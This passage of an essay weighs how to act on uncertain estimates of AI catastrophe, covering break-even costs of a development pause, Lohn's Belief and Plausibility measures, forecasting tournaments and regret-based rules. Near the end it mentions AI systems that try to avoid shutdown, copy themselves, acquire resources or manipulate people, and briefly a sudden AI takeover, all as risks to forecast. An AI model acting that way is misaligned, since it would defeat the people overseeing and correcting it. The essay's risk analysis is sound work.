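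They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They intend to repeat the tests regularly with newer models, which is sensible because such results can soon be out of date.

This requires a judgement about likelihood, though not a p(doom). Making resilience the central defence is a good plan if AI causes a series of damaging shocks that societies can recover from, but a much worse one if the main danger is a sudden takeover that leaves nobody able to recover. Its supporters must therefore think such a takeover fairly unlikely.

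### The probability behind a refusal

A reader made a similar point about the 2024 essay in the comments at AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published it. When preparing for one future makes another worse, the reader argued, any choice between them reflects a view of how likely each one is. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cost Americans $20 trillion and halve the risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, the survival of 340 million Americans is worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the pause breaks even at a risk of

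$20 trillion ÷ (0.5 × $3.4 quadrillion) = 1.2%

A government that accepts these figures but rejects the pause as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 1.2%, whether or not any official has said so. The EPA did something similar when it stopped putting a dollar value on cleaner air, because it kept the costs to industry in the analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number themselves. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They commented that this was about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. They also wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another newsletter reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They later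 supported the claim with arguments about stolen models and shared flaws, but these are also predictions about a situation with no past cases.

A third reader imagined reliable but vague news that aliens would reach Earth in 20 years. People would have no past cases or theory to work from, yet hardly anyone would conclude there was nothing to prepare for. But the comparison assumes the aliens are definitely coming, while whether superintelligence will arrive is part of the dispute.

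Ignorance doesn't justify a high probability either. titotal describes an imaginary friend, Ed, who knows almost nothing about supervolcanoes. Ed puts the chance of an enormous eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because he thinks anything lower would be overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is about 700 times too high.

### Forecasts with a date

Forecasters can at least build a track record on events whose outcomes will soon be known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Progress on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, was near the top of what the forecasters had thought possible. Steinhardt's own predictions and those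 of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

Some questions of this kind are already part of existing projects. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The institute says its expert panel now also forecasts losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

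Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts like these but warn that a question can be easy to score and still be unhelpful. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Harford tells a similar story about a mainframe maker whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes, laptops or games consoles.

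Much of the critique still holds despite these replies. Nobody has the kind of evidence insurers use to show that 5% is a better estimate than 0.5%, and a survey median is a poor reason to ban anything. A good record of predicting test scores is only weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction. But an unreliable estimate can still justify a cheap precaution.

A reader of the essay raised a harder problem. Economists can estimate how much the climate would warm if nobody tried to cut emissions. It makes less sense to ask how dangerous AI would be if nobody tried to make it safe, because companies want their products to do what customers ask. People who answer p(doom) questions must therefore assume some amount of safety work, and they rarely say how much. Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating the risk with and without a particular measure, as the 2025 biosecurity study did for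 DNA screening and safeguards on AI models. A government also needs those estimates to decide whether to adopt the measure.

### Two very different estimates of 25%

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests adding two measures, Belief and Plausibility. He thinks most of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge rather than randomness.

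He illustrates this with a six-sided die. Three of its faces are visible, one with a star and two blank, and nobody knows what is on the other three. How likely is the die to land on a star?

- The evidence guarantees only one star among the six faces, so the Belief in a star is 1/6.
- One of the three visible faces has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.
- Only two faces are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

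For an AI catastrophe, Lohn would ask an expert to divide 100% among evidence for it (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N*

probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

Two experts can both give a probability of 25% and mean very different things by it.

| | For | Against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
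| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert who claims to know everything relevant | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who claims to know almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert thinks AI is like a gamble with known odds. The second has hardly any evidence either way, and the 25% comes from dividing one tiny amount by another. More research probably wouldn't change the first expert's estimate, but it could move the second's almost anywhere.

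The method may also explain some of the disagreement about AI. In the eight-week debate between sceptics and concerned experts, Lohn takes the sceptics' probability to be about 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.05%, with the sceptics claiming strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group claiming almost total ignorance. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the concerned group gave positive arguments for expecting a disaster. But nobody asked the participants the extra questions that would show how much of the gap was due to ignorance.

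A government still has to decide what to do about the ignorance, and neither of the two methods here is obviously right. Lohn's formula for probability leaves the ignorance out, which for the die means assuming that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. The other method divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. Each hidden face is then equally likely to be blank or to have a star, so the probability of a star is 5/12, or 42%. The same method raises the second expert's probability from 25% to 49.9%.

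Combining experts' estimates is also a problem. Suppose two independent experts have Beliefs of 15% and 20%. If neither knows which way the rest of the evidence points, their combined Belief is 32%. If both are sure it points against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is only 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules an analyst uses to handle their disagreement. Lohn acknowledges that these differences are an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be trying to quantify something unknowable, with less practice at giving Beliefs than at giving probabilities.

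The extra questions would probably be worth asking anyway, since they take only a few minutes. If the whole range between Belief and Plausibility lies above a precaution's break-even point, a government can reasonably act without narrowing that range. The second expert's range runs from 0.1% to 99.7%, so whether the $20 trillion pause is justified depends almost entirely on what that expert doesn't know.

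### One threshold and several forecasts

In Jones's formula, the break-even risk is about 0.33% over ten years. Above that, it is worth spending at least something to reduce the danger. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, that is about 0.05% a decade, or a seventh of the threshold. A forecast of 5% over the same period comes to about 0.65% a decade, twice the threshold. On this comparison, the 5% forecast justifies at least a little spending, while the superforecasters' median justifies none.

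However, the forecasts and the threshold don't cover the same dates. In Jones's model the danger arrives once, after ten years. The superforecasters gave only 0.0001% by 2030, so they expected most of the danger later, and their figure for the coming decade may be even lower than 0.05%. The 5% forecast is also below the threshold if less than about a fifteenth of that probability falls in the next ten years.

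They also describe different disasters. Jones's model is about extinction, but the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey includes permanent disempowerment. When the question covered the next 100 years, their median was again 5%, or about 0.5% a decade. If half of that risk is of disempowerment without extinction, the risk of extinction is 0.25% a decade, which isn't enough.

The 2026 expert panel put the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If the risk after 2030 is spread evenly, that comes to about 0.8% over the next ten years. An average person's risk of dying would be about 0.8% if every such catastrophe killed everyone and about 0.08% if it killed only a tenth. The same forecast can therefore put the risk well above or well below the threshold, depending on the assumed death toll.

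The threshold is no more certain than the forecasts. Correcting Jones's break-even risk to count all ten years of spending raises it tenfold, to about 3.3%. The 5% forecast would then exceed that threshold only if at least two-thirds of the forecast risk fell within the decade. The two forecasts themselves differ by a factor of 13. People who agree about the danger could easily disagree about the budget because they have different views on what the money would achieve.

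### Measures that pay off across a wide range

Some precautions are so cheap that the disagreement over probabilities hardly matters. Shulman and Thornley would spend up to $10 billion on AI safety research over ten years. The table shows how much of the risk of extinction that research, or a $20 trillion pause, would have to remove to justify its cost, with American lives valued at $10 million each.

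| Risk of extinction over the decade | Share the research must remove | Share the pause must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | Not worth it at any share | Not worth it at any share |
| 0.05% | 0.6% | Not worth it at any share |
| 0.65% | 0.05% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.006% | 12% |

Two people who put the risk at 0.05% and 5% can both support the research if they think it would remove a hundredth of the danger, but they can't settle the argument about the pause this way. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% should support neither measure as protection from extinction, so even a cheap precaution isn't justified at every estimate of the risk.

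The same research might pay off for other reasons, such as making today's products more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor look for measures with this kind of benefit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they list policies that should help whether AI develops slowly or becomes superintelligent:

- funding research on AI risks and hiring more technical experts in government
- requiring developers to be open about high-stakes systems and to report harmful incidents
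- protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers from retaliation or legal threats
- building early warning systems and helping defenders, such as software developers, to use AI

California's reporting law is an example, since incident reports are useful to someone worried about cyberattacks as well as to someone worried about extinction.

But not every policy fits on such a list. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage competition and the release of models that anyone can download, because they fear concentrated power and want defenders to have good tools. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restricting access might help contain a superintelligence but give a few companies more power. They don't think a compromise would work. They recommend pursuing the open approach cautiously and being ready to change course. Nobody can recall a model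 once people have downloaded it, so this plan is reasonable only if governments get a warning in time and can still act on it.

### Choosing by the worst case

A government could ignore probabilities and choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule seems to favour a pause, because everybody could die if AI development continues, whereas a pause might only mean slower growth and fewer new products.

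A pause has terrible possible outcomes too. A pandemic might kill billions of people whom AI-designed vaccines could have saved. A less careful country might ignore the pause and build the dangerous system first. And a pause that halves the risk of extinction leaves the other half in place, so the worst outcome of both policies is that everyone dies. A rule that compares policies only by their worst outcomes therefore favors neither. An analyst could leave out the least likely disasters, but deciding which ones are unlikely enough to ignore again requires probabilities.

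A milder rule is to choose the policy that would leave people with the least to regret if it turned out to be wrong. Suppose the risk of extinction over the decade could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, and the $20 trillion pause would halve it. If the risk is 0.05%, the benefits of the pause are worth less than $1 trillion, so pausing loses about $19 trillion. If the risk is 5%, refusing the pause saves $20 trillion but gives up benefits worth $85 trillion, a loss of $65 trillion. Refusing risks the larger loss, so the rule favours the pause.

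Suppose the highest believable risk is 1.5% instead of 5%. Refusing the pause could then cost only about $5.5 trillion, and the rule favours refusing. The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each risk level is, but someone still has to choose the highest believable risk, and people who disagree about p(doom) will disagree about that too. The rule also gives extreme forecasts more influence than moderate ones, which is strange when critics already consider the forecasts unreliable.

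Worst-case reasoning is still useful when a government can reverse one policy, such as a pause, but not the other, such as a launch. That difference is a good reason to wait if important evidence will arrive soon, but it doesn't show how long to wait if the evidence might take decades.

### Which questions are worth answering?

If the probability matters to a decision, it helps to know what would change it. An event that would change a forecast a lot can still be a poor subject for a question if it is very unlikely. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and would raise it to 90% after a certain kind of disaster, but gives that disaster only a one in 1,000 chance. Learning whether it happened would change the estimate by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. Suppose another question has a 20% chance of a yes, which would raise the estimate to 30%, and an 80% chance of a no, which would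 lower it to 5%. Learning the answer would change the estimate by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points on average.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this idea to look for better questions about AI. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would make them much more or less worried about extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for judging the outcome. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

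The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This isn't surprising, because forecasting websites mostly choose questions that are interesting in themselves. One of the less informative questions was about whether machines would reach parity with human intelligence.

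The most informative question was whether AI would cause many deaths and the response would be ineffective. Another was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would take away basic rights on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or stopping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. A third was whether, by 2050, developers would have to disable or destroy an AI system that cost more than $5 million because it had begun acquiring resources, manipulating people or copying itself.

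Most questions were rated by only eight people, so the ranking is weak evidence of what other forecasters would find informative. The experts were highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effects of expertise from those of prior opinion. Both groups found questions about concrete harm informative, but the experts gave more weight to whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. Even the best question scored only 6.3% of the maximum, so no single answer is likely to settle the argument.

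The answer to a question may change people's estimates of the risk without changing what they should do. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20% would support the pause that breaks even at 1.2%, and would still support it after learning something that raised their estimate to 40% or lowered it to 15%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might learn something that raises their estimate to 8% or lowers it to 0.5%. Those changes are smaller in percentage points, but at 0.5% the pause would no longer be worth its cost.

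Timing also matters, because a yes to the top-ranked question would come only after AI had killed a large number of people and the response had failed. A government that needs to act before then would learn more from a question that can be answered earlier, such as whether AI systems try to avoid shutdown in tests, even if that answer changed the estimate less.
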